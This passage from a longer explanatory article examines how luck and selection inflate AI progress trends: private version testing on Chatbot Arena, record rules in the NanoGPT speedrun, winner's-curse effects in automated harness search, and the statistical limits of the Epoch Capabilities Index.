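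The operators replied that the confidence intervals for the one model's two ratings overlapped, and that the researchers had left those intervals out. The current version of the paper includes them. The operators also rejected the training experiment as evidence about the Arena because ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. That difference does limit what the experiment shows about the Arena, although Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena rankings.

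The two sides' estimates of how much luck raises the top score are fairly close. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for the best of 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each. Their approximation overestimates the gain. The exact expected maximum is 14.3 points, not far from the operators' 11. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether picking a version that is truly better should count as bias.

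### Better versions and lucky ones

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, collects 3,000 votes on each, and publishes the one with the highest rating. On average, luck alone will put that rating 2.00 standard errors, or 12.7 points, above the version's true rating.

Now suppose the true ratings of the versions have a standard deviation of τ, while the votes add an error of σ. The winner's rating will be higher than that of the average version by about

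2.00 × √(τ² + σ²)

A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this is a real difference in quality, and the rest is luck. With σ at 6.3 points, the gains in rating points are:

| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Total gain | Real | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

When the versions differ more, the total gain is larger but less of it comes from luck. A large gain from private testing is therefore weak evidence that a rating is inflated. Singh and colleagues use the 20-point spread in the last row as an illustration. Nobody outside the companies knows the usual spread, and the single pair of Cohere models is not enough to estimate it.

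*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) starts from a published lead and calculates how many hidden versions there could have been before chance might explain it. On a fixed test, versions of one model offer fewer separate chances of a lucky score than unrelated models do, and the same is true of similar image classifiers. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. This reduction in the correction should be smaller on the Arena, where each version gets its own voters and requests.

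They then examined 394 cases in which one model led the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed tests. Ordinary noise could explain 391 of these leads, so hidden selection could change the conclusion for only three. One of those three would lose its statistical support if the developer had chosen from three or more versions.

### Votes from before the release

According to their reply, Arena's operators used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing". The votes that helped a company choose a version therefore also counted towards its published rating. Luck in those votes would not have affected the rating if Arena had started counting again on release day.

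The operators promised that, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark such ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. In September 2025 they introduced a broader rule, which labels any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary". Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the label stays until there are "enough" new votes, but the policy doesn't state a number. Companies may still test several versions and withdraw an unreleased one during testing. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it continues the test and publishes the result.

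The label warns readers but does not remove the effect of luck on the rating. If Arena keeps the old votes and weights all votes equally, the error from luck shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. A rating that was 12.7 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be 7.6 points too high after 2,000 new ones, and 6.3 points too high after 3,000. Reducing the error to 1.3 points would take 27,000 new votes. The operators are right that the bias tends to zero, but whether it does so "quickly" depends on how many new votes a model gets.

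Many models stop getting new battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer over seven weeks in spring 2025. When Arena retires a model, any luck left in its rating stays there.

Arena can remove old votes from a model's rating. In July 2026 it restricted the ratings of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to votes from 1 July onwards on four of its leaderboards. It gave no reason in the changelog. Excluding the anonymous votes that any model received before its release would remove this source of luck from the public ratings.

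### What would make the trend too steep

As with any best-of-k reporting, private testing makes the trend too steep only if selection increases over time.

Suppose the true top rating rises by 100 points a year for two years. The first model on the chart was the only version its developer tested, and the last is the best-scoring of 27 equally good versions. The measured slope would be 106 points a year, with the extra 6 points due to luck. If the 27 versions instead had a true spread of 20 points, luck would add only 2 points a year. The last model would then be 38 points better than an average version, but that improvement would reflect a real preference among Arena voters.

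Testing 100 equally good versions per release instead of 27 would add only 3.2 points. Going from one version to several matters more, as does the number of companies that do so. For a trend line through all models, the bias grows with the share of developers who publish the best of several versions. For a frontier trend line, only developers near the top matter, and large companies did most of the private testing that Singh and colleagues found.

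A chart of today's ratings can tilt even if companies' habits stay the same, because the share of votes from before release differs between models. Older models have had time to collect new votes, while the latest ones may still rely on the votes that got them selected. The right-hand end of the line will then be slightly too high. Using each model's rating from the day it was listed would avoid this tilt but leave the luck in every point.

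Private testing appears to have increased at first. LMArena dates its evaluations for model developers to March 2024, and by April 2025 it had counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models across text, images and other categories. A chart that begins in 2023 therefore includes a period before the practice was common. But the total does not show how many versions companies tested per release, or whether that number was growing. Singh and colleagues' count covers a single three-month period, and no comparable count has appeared since.

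Arena's revenue is an indirect sign that private testing has grown. Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the $100 million to the paid evaluation service. Some of that revenue may come from businesses choosing between finished models, so we can't use it to calculate how many private versions were tested.

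Other changes affect how much luck influences each version's rating. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new source, which it said would increase the daily total and narrow the confidence intervals. More votes make lucky ratings less likely. But the current policy allows a listing after as few as 1,000 votes, though Arena says it typically waits for more. At that minimum, the best of 27 equally good versions would be rated 22 points too high, compared with 15.5 points at the earlier threshold of 2,000.

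Tuning models to Arena voters could exaggerate the slope far more than luck does. On the Arena's scale, the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% in the ArenaHard experiment would equal about 200 points. This is a poor estimate of what any company gained, because the experiment used one small model, an automatic judge and a baseline trained without Arena data. But new votes would not remove such a gain, because voters really would prefer the tuned model. If developers have tuned for the Arena more each year, its ratings have risen faster than the models' general ability, much as practice on the test task raised scores in mathematics.

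The share of requests in languages other than English also grew, from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Retired models never receive the newer requests, so a comparison between a 2023 model and a 2026 one depends on a chain of battles over different requests. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and found that retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. The effect could make the slope steeper or shallower, depending on whether the older models would have done better or worse on the new requests.

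## The NanoGPT speedrun: a trend built from small records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public programming contest in which anyone can download the record-setting code and time it again. Outsiders can't do this with the private versions that companies tested on Chatbot Arena. Many of the speedrun's records improved on the previous one by about 1% or less, so the contest is a good place to check whether small improvements add up.

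Contestants train a small language model until it predicts web text well enough, and the fastest program holds the record. The contest's online repository, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), requires everyone to use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the FineWeb text collection, and to reach a validation loss of 3.28. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text held back from training. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. At a loss of 3.28, p is typically e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27.

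The first program, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes. Keller Jordan maintains the contest. His work on lucky training runs helped explain the CIFAR-10 results.

### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The table shows some of the records. Times up to October 2025 come from the repository.

| Date | Time in seconds | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 2,700 | Karpathy's program |
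| 4 October 2024 | 1,494 | Muon, a new training method |
| 19 November 2024 | 302 | FlexAttention, a faster way to process long texts |
| 26 January 2025 | 176 | Smaller batches of training text |
| 24 May 2025 | 181 | None (the January program, timed again) |
| 24 October 2025 | 141 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
| June 2026 | 77 | Work by an automated research system |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 | Hints from short sequences of tokens |

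The June 2026 time comes from a post collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), which credits the AI company Recursive with lowering the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. The latest time comes from Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026), which started from a record of 39.9 seconds.

Brunborg calls this last record a larger improvement than all the earlier ones since the start of 2025 combined. That is true as a ratio but not in seconds saved. The earlier records cut the time from 214 seconds to 39.9, a factor of 5.4 and a saving of 174 seconds, while Brunborg's cut it by a further factor of 6.0 but saved only 33 seconds. A sixfold gain is far too large to be luck. But the method gives the model retrieved hints, so anyone who uses the contest to measure how efficiently people train networks has to decide whether to plot it with the earlier records.

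In the speedrun's first six months, the record time halved about every eight weeks. But between May and October 2025 it fell by 22%, a rate at which halving would take 14 months. That drop took 20 records, ten of which saved less than 1% each.

### When the clock changed

After record 21, in January 2025, the organisers changed how they timed programs. They began timing ten training steps that they had previously left out, which added 0.85 seconds, and they banned a setting that saved about 3 seconds of running time but needed 25 minutes of untimed preparation. They reran record 21 under the new rules, and again in May with newer software. Its time rose from 176.0 seconds to 179.8 and then 180.8.

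Without the re-timing, a chart's frontier line would wrongly show no progress from January until record 25 in July. Records 22, 23 and 24 took between 178 and 179.4 seconds, all slower than the original time for record 21, so the line would leave them out. Together they had saved 2.8 seconds, but the changes of clock and software had added 4.8 seconds.

The repository lists both re-timings and labels them "not a new record", so readers can measure each later record from the right starting point. In metric learning, by contrast, most later authors never reran the old methods.

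### What a record has to prove

Because of seed noise, a contestant could shorten the training a little too much and submit a lucky run that still reached 3.28. To prevent this, the rules require enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the program's mean loss is 3.28 or lower.

Suppose the losses of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0015 and a contestant makes ten runs. The standard error of their mean is 0.0015/√10, or 0.00047. To pass the usual one-sided t-test, the mean has to be at least 2.82 standard errors below the target of 3.28, so it can be no higher than about 3.2787. Honest contestants therefore have to train slightly longer than the target requires, which makes their record times a little slow.

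The test applies only to the loss, so it doesn't show that the new program is faster than the old one. Some of the claimed savings are tiny. Record 28 lowered the time from 169.0 to 168.7 seconds, a difference that could easily come from variation in the timing.

An OpenAI contest in which entrants train the best model they can in ten minutes has a stricter standard. Its rules page, *Record submissions*, requires a new entry to beat the old record by at least 0.005 nats, the unit of the loss, again at p < 0.01. This margin keeps out trivial records, but it would also reject small real improvements, which made up much of the speedrun's progress in 2025.

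The organisers also waived the loss test for changes that only speed up the computation, since these should not affect what the model learns. This let an error through. The contributor who set record 24 later ran statistical tests and found that records 23 and 24 had a mean loss of 3.281, just above the target. Records 22 and 25 probably missed it too.

 

Jordan let all four records stand. The most likely cause of the problem was a change Jordan had made while re-timing record 21, and record 26 brought the loss back below 3.28. With the figures assumed above, a program whose true mean loss was 3.281 would pass the test less than once in 10,000 tries, so the organisers would almost certainly have caught the problem if they had required the test.

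### How many false records a 1% threshold lets in

If a program's true mean loss is exactly at the limit, it has a 1% chance of passing by luck. Among 100 such programs, one would pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Among 1,000, about ten would pass.

AI agents make numbers like these realistic. The AI company Prime Intellect reported in May 2026 that its agents had made about 10,000 runs on a related track of the contest. If each submission needs ten runs, that is enough for 1,000 tests, which could produce up to ten false passes. The real number of false passes should be much lower, because most failed ideas miss the target by more than a small margin.

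The rule, however, requires "enough run logs" to reach significance, which a contestant could read as permission to keep adding runs until the test passes. Checking ten times at even intervals and stopping at the first pass raises the chance of a false pass from 1% to about 4%.

False records do limited damage here because the target loss is fixed at 3.28. If a program with a true loss of 3.2803 wrongly passes, the next program must still reach 3.28, so the errors don't accumulate from one record to the next.

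### Why the small steps add up

Contestants normally start from the current record's code. This rules out the weak baselines that inflated gains in document retrieval, and means a technique counts only if it helps when added to everything already in the program.

The total speedup can be measured without adding up the individual steps. Anyone can run Karpathy's program and record 41 on the same chips and compare their times, 2,700 seconds and 141 seconds, which differ by a factor of 19.2. If luck had taken two seconds off record 41's time, the true factor would be 18.9.

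The amount of training text, measured in tokens, offers a second check because it has no timing noise. Karpathy's program needed 10 billion tokens, 13.7 times as many as the 0.73 billion needed by the October 2025 record. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from processing each token faster. Some of that came from newer software. Record 25 only upgraded PyTorch, the programming library, and saved 4.2 seconds. Karpathy's program might also run faster with the upgrade.

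This openness is why *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the speedrun to estimate how quickly training methods improve. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had not published many of the 2025 improvements anywhere else.

### Muon outside the contest

Even a reliable trend for one small model may overstate the rate of progress for larger ones. Record 3 came from Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting a network's internal numbers during training. Jordan and colleagues say a network trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same amount of text as one trained with Adam, the usual optimizer.

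*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers after tuning each one carefully. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard version of Adam. It found that most of the gains were smaller than claimed, partly because the earlier papers had tuned AdamW less carefully than the new optimizers. The best optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

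Muon's advantage in the speedrun looks real, but the contest's model has only 0.124 billion parameters, which puts it at the small end of the range, where the advantage is largest. The repository has a similar comparison for the whole program. Jordan and colleagues scaled up the version of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the older GPT-2 model of that size for $233, which is 2.5 times cheaper than the $576 for Karpathy's program. On the small model, the records from that day were 3.4 and 3.8 times faster than Karpathy's program.

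### Searches that keep whatever scores higher

Many automated research systems use a simpler rule than the speedrun's. They try a change, keep it if the score rises, and build on it. Each new change then has to beat the last winning score, which was probably inflated by luck.

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, measured how much luck contributes to a winning score. They used an AI model to improve a harness, the software that gives a language model its instructions and tools, without changing the language model. In each round the AI model proposed two edits, and the researchers ran each edited version four times on 48 travel-planning tasks. They rejected an edit if, among other things, it scored more than 0.02 below the current version, and kept the better of any that remained. Then they ran the winner four more times to get a fresh score for the next round.

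The table shows three rounds. Both gains are measured from the fresh score of the round before.

| Round | Score when accepted | Fresh score | Apparent gain | Gain in fresh scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.316 | 0.282 | 0.073 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| 11 | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

Adding up the apparent gains gives 0.154, about two and a half times the 0.063 in the fresh scores.

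The excess in these rounds is probably larger than usual. It averages 0.030 in the table, but picking the better of two equally good versions should add only 0.0065. That estimate comes from a standard deviation of about 0.023 for a single run, which gives an average of four runs an error of 0.0115. Tian and colleagues chose the three rounds from ten to illustrate the winner's curse, and the fresh scores are also noisy. In a second search, with a larger language model, the three accepted edits scored 0.380, 0.379 and 0.374 at first and 0.377, 0.366 and 0.390 when measured again, so their average did not change.

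### Ratchet slippage

A lucky score can also hold back later progress. Suppose the researchers had kept 0.327 as the standard after round 10, when the harness's true score was about 0.288. An edit that raised the true score to 0.300 would look like a loss of 0.027, and they would reject it. Tian and colleagues call this ratchet slippage. It happened in an earlier search, where one lucky result set the standard too high and the next eight edits all failed against it.

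On a chart, this would appear as a sudden advance, partly due to luck, followed by a plateau, partly due to the rule. Slippage can also hide a decline. In another early search, which compared each edit with the previous round's score, four accepted edits together made the system worse.

The remedy is to measure the winner again after every acceptance and use only the new score as the standard. Nobody selected that score for being high, so it is right on average. With two candidates per round, this increases the number of test runs by half.

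Rerunning the same 48 tasks can't show whether the edits help only on those tasks, so Tian and colleagues kept another 72 tasks out of the search. The smaller model gained 0.143 on the original 48 tasks and 0.133 on the 72 held-out tasks, and the larger one gained 0.056 and 0.119. Most of the progress was therefore real. A few accepted edits had no effect, including one that relied on a file that didn't exist, and the researchers now check that an edit's code has run before they judge it.

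### What lists of records can't show

Most AI benchmarks lack both the speedrun's repeated runs and its fresh measurement after each record. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, using results collected up to November 2021. They also studied 1,731 records from video game speedrunning, the hobby of completing games quickly that gave the NanoGPT contest its name.

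In both cases the improvements tended to shrink as records accumulated. For AI benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla fitted the equation

log(improvement) = α + β log t + ε

where t is the number of the record, ε is random variation, and the improvement is the fall in log(error rate/(1 − error rate)). They estimated an average β of −0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.69 to −0.46. Each time the number of records doubles, the typical improvement shrinks by about a third.

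Records set by luck alone, among equally good models, also rise in shrinking steps, so this pattern may not reflect a law of diminishing returns. With normally distributed errors, such records have a β of about −0.6, which lies inside the interval.

The size of the improvements is evidence against pure luck. The fitted first improvement is typically about 5 percentage points for a model that gets half the answers wrong. Chance alone would produce that only if single scores had a standard error of around 10 points, as on a test with only 25 questions. Real progress must explain much of the rise, but we can't tell how much from the records, because each is a single published score. Estimating the role of luck would require repeated runs to measure the noise and a count of failed attempts. The speedrun's logs include repeated runs, but nobody knows how many failed attempts went unreported.

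Erdil and Sevilla concluded that sudden large improvements were unlikely but could not be ruled out. The speedrun followed the usual pattern of shrinking gains until late 2025. Early records cut the time by as much as 30%, and later ones mostly cut it by 1% or 2%. A forecast based on that trend would not have predicted Brunborg's sixfold gain.

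## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one trend from many benchmarks

The NanoGPT speedrun follows one small model on one task. Measuring AI progress in general requires results from many tests and a way to combine them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the work and helped to write the paper.

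An index like this should favour the view that noise does little to distort long-run measurements, because a lucky score on one test tends to cancel an unlucky score on another. Ho and colleagues also used the index to test the opposing view directly, by comparing benchmarks that AI companies publicise with ones they don't.

### Why single benchmarks run out

A benchmark can't reliably separate two models that both score close to 100%, or both close to zero, because noise hides any difference in ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models are near the highest score anyone has reached and nobody can reliably tell them apart. It found that 29 of the 60 language benchmarks studied were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be.

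A trend line through one benchmark therefore flattens near the maximum score even if progress continues. Moving to a harder benchmark starts a new line near zero, with no obvious way to join it to the old one. A rise from 20% to 40% on the new benchmark could be a larger or smaller advance than a rise from 60% to 80% on the old one.

### How to join them

Ho and colleagues assume that one number describes each model's capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale. The model's expected score is

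score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

The equation lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scored 73% on an old benchmark, model B scored 50% on a new one, and a third model scored 88% on the old and 27% on the new. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the third model is two units above the old benchmark and one unit below the new one, so the new benchmark is three units harder. Model A is one unit above the old benchmark. Model B's 50% puts it level with the new benchmark, three units above the old one, so B is two units ahead of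 A.

The full procedure works the same way with many more models:

1. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.
2. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Otherwise, adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would fit the data equally well.
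3. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.
4. They plotted each model's capability against its release date and drew a line through the models that had set a record.

Release dates play no part in the first three steps, so the method does not assume that newer models are better.

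The 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Predicted scores typically differ from actual scores by about 10 points, which is more than the sampling noise on most of these tests. Some of this gap is real specialisation, since Claude models do better than predicted on the software engineering tasks in SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test based on images. Differences in how people ran the tests also contribute.

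### A steady slope from uncertain scores

Among record-setting models, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To test how much this result depended on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues refitted everything 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time. The median slope was 0.54, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64.

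The choice of starting date matters about as much as the noise. The main analysis begins in 2023 because earlier data are sparse. When Ho and colleagues included the earlier models, the slope fell to 0.42, outside the original interval.

The public index uses a larger scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One of the paper's units equals about 24 points on that scale, so 0.55 units is about 13 points. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the current slope at 14 points a year, measured from the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) in September 2024. The table shows some of the record-setting models.

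| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9 to 152.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
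| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The latest scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, or two and a half months of progress. That is too much to rank the leaders, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were all within 1.5 points of each other in the September data. The slope of the trend is much more certain. The 13 records since September 2024 typically lie about 1.2 points from the trend line, which implies a standard error of about 0.6 points a year on a slope of 14.

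Estimates based on the slope can still be very rough. Ho and colleagues used the capability scores to calculate how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability has fallen. The result depends on how much capability rises with computing power, which they could estimate from only three families of Llama models. Their central estimate is a sixfold fall each year, but the three families individually give about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold.

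### The test for gaming and selective reporting

If companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, or report mainly their good results, their models should look better on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. The other benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so they compared only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, nine that were optimized-for and ten that were not.

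They estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group of benchmarks, and repeated this with different benchmarks fixing the scale. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they split the benchmarks at random many times and measured the gap between the two halves. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark fixed the scale, so the gap was not statistically significant.

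At 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units is 2.6 months of progress. The paper calls this a sixth of a year, or two months, which would require a slope of about 0.72 units a year. Ho and colleagues may have used the faster rate of 0.689 that they found for the period after April 2024, which gives 2.1 months, but the estimated gap is small at either rate.

However, the test could easily have missed a larger gap. The average p-value of 0.22 implies that the difference between two random groups of benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in one direction or both. A real gap would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to detect it four times out of five.

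Even a gap that large would leave the slope unchanged if it was the same for every model. In the worst case, the gap grew steadily from zero at the start of 2023 until the data end in November 2025. A final gap of 0.12 units would then add about 0.04 units a year to the slope, and one of 0.39 would add about 0.13, or a quarter of the measured rate. The true effect should be smaller, because the index also includes benchmarks that companies don't publicise.

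The comparison has other weaknesses. The publicised group leans towards mathematics and programming, while the other includes games, story writing and computer-aided design, so a gap could reflect real differences in skill. Practice for a publicised test may also improve scores on similar unpublicised tests, as it did when researchers trained models on MMLU-style exercises. Scores in both groups would then be inflated, and the gap between them would understate the inflation.

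AI developers supply many of the scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices that uses a later version of Epoch's database, found that 26% of the scores came from the model's developer, 23% from Epoch's own tests, and most of the rest from independent leaderboards. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that Zhu used to link old models to new ones.

### Selection inside the index

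The index has two selection steps. In one, Ho and colleagues keep only a model's highest score on a benchmark when it has several from different test settings. This is best-of-k reporting, although some of the difference between settings is real rather than noise.

The effect on the index is probably small. In Zhu's data, only 357 of 3,796 model-benchmark pairs had more than one published score, and those had about three each. If the scores within a pair varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of three would be about 4 points too high. Averaged over all pairs, that is 0.4 points. For a benchmark with an α of 1 and a score near 50%, this raises the estimated capability by about 0.016 units, or ten days of progress. The inflation may have grown, because leading models probably have more scores to choose from than most, and people can run newer reasoning models with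 different amounts of thinking time.

The other step is to draw the trend only through record scores, which risks favoring lucky ones. For example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 and is on the frontier line, but a June 2023 version scores 121.9 and is not. The June version may really have been worse, or the March score may be partly luck.

As a check on this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends not only to the record-setting models but also to the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they had set a record. Its main conclusions did not change.

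### Why a change of slope is harder to establish

Many people use the index to ask whether progress is speeding up. This takes much more data than showing that progress is happening.

Suppose an analyst splits a trend in half and fits a line to each half. Each half has half as many models and covers half the time, so the standard error of its slope is about 2.8 times that of the full trend's slope. Subtracting one slope from the other multiplies the error by another √2, so the standard error of the change in slope is about four times that of the full trend's slope.

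In the example with twenty models over four years, the slope was 5 points a year with a standard error of 0.37. The change in slope between the first and second halves would have a standard error of about 1.5. Scores clearly rose, but an acceleration from 5 to 7 points a year would be hard to tell from noise. Reducing the standard error of the change to 0.37 would require 16 times as many models.

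In practice the analyst doesn't know when the change happened and picks the date that gives the best fit. This is another form of selection, because random bumps in the data create many possible dates to choose from.

To measure the problem, Ho and colleagues simulated a series of models in which capability began to grow faster at a set date. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and fitted the index to those scores. They then drew a frontier line with one bend, placed where it fitted best, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope increased by more than a chosen factor.

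With moderate noise, this method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

When the simulated progress was perfectly steady, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a report of one would multiply the odds that progress had really accelerated by only 2.6. Someone who had thought an acceleration 20% likely should then consider it about 40% likely.

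### Did progress speed up in 2024?

On the real data, the method found a bend in the trend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the factor of two that Ho and colleagues required for a detection, and even a detection would have been weak evidence given the rate of false alarms.

Epoch AI has since found more support for an acceleration. After extending the data back to December 2021, it estimated that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warned that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. It also noted a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the testing organisation METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI models can complete.

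The April 2026 report used a stricter method. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date, to the early part of each series. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that follows noise in the early data should predict those months poorly.

On three of the four measures tested (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit better than a single straight line. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the separate lines, so the data are not enough to tell whether there was one sudden change. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks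 called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

In the September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. The lower figure depends heavily on GPT-4. The next record, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and was only 0.3 points higher. Over the following year, up to GPT-4.5, models without reasoning gained 11 points. If GPT-4 is left out, a line through the same records rises by 10.8 points a year, and the reasoning models would have improved only about a third faster.

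GPT-4 belongs on the chart because it was well ahead of its rivals. But its score is one of the least certain and has the most influence on the early slope. If the March version's true score was 121.9, the same as the June version's, the early slope would be about 8. Progress did speed up on this scale, but the evidence doesn't show whether the rate doubled.

Reasoning models also can't account for all of the increase, because the faster rise began in early 2024 and the first reasoning model appeared that September. They did bring a jump, with their trend line starting almost 5 points above the line for other models.

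### A second acceleration?

It is too early to tell from the index whether progress has sped up again in the past year. The record rose at a rate of 15 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 18 points a year if measured from GPT-5 Pro, two months after GPT-5. The next record was almost exactly on the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing that researcher's work, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in mid-September 2026, when the trend predicted 165.8.

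Ho and colleagues advise combining any alarm from the index with other evidence. Direct access to AI companies could provide some. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The estimate is consistent with the index's straight line, because faster research takes time to show up in released models. But outsiders can't easily check the estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR considered much of it open to several interpretations.

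### A scale without natural units

A more basic objection is that a slope in index points may not mean much. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nothing guarantees that a rise from 130 to 140 on the index is as large an improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size in this sense.

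The spacing on the index comes from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. With α at 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. If capability rose linearly with score, the first rise would be about three times the second. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with limits at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the curve did, so the data don't determine which spacing is right.

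Lewis concedes that changing the curve would mostly affect small details. Replacing each model's index value with its rank gives a very similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks are a poor measure of speed, because a company could double the number of steps by releasing twice as many small upgrades.

Lewis's larger worry is that the benchmarks changed along with the models. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, about when reasoning models did. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have an average α about 1.5 times that of older ones. The fitting procedure can separate the effect of sharper tests from that of faster-improving models only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve. If that assumption is wrong, the new tests could have exaggerated the gains of the models they suited best. The bend in 2024 would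 then be partly an artefact, and METR's time horizon might be distorted in the same way, because it also combines easier and harder sets of tasks.

Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. WeirdML did not change and showed no acceleration, which fits the idea, but this also fits Epoch's explanation that developers had not trained their models for such tasks.

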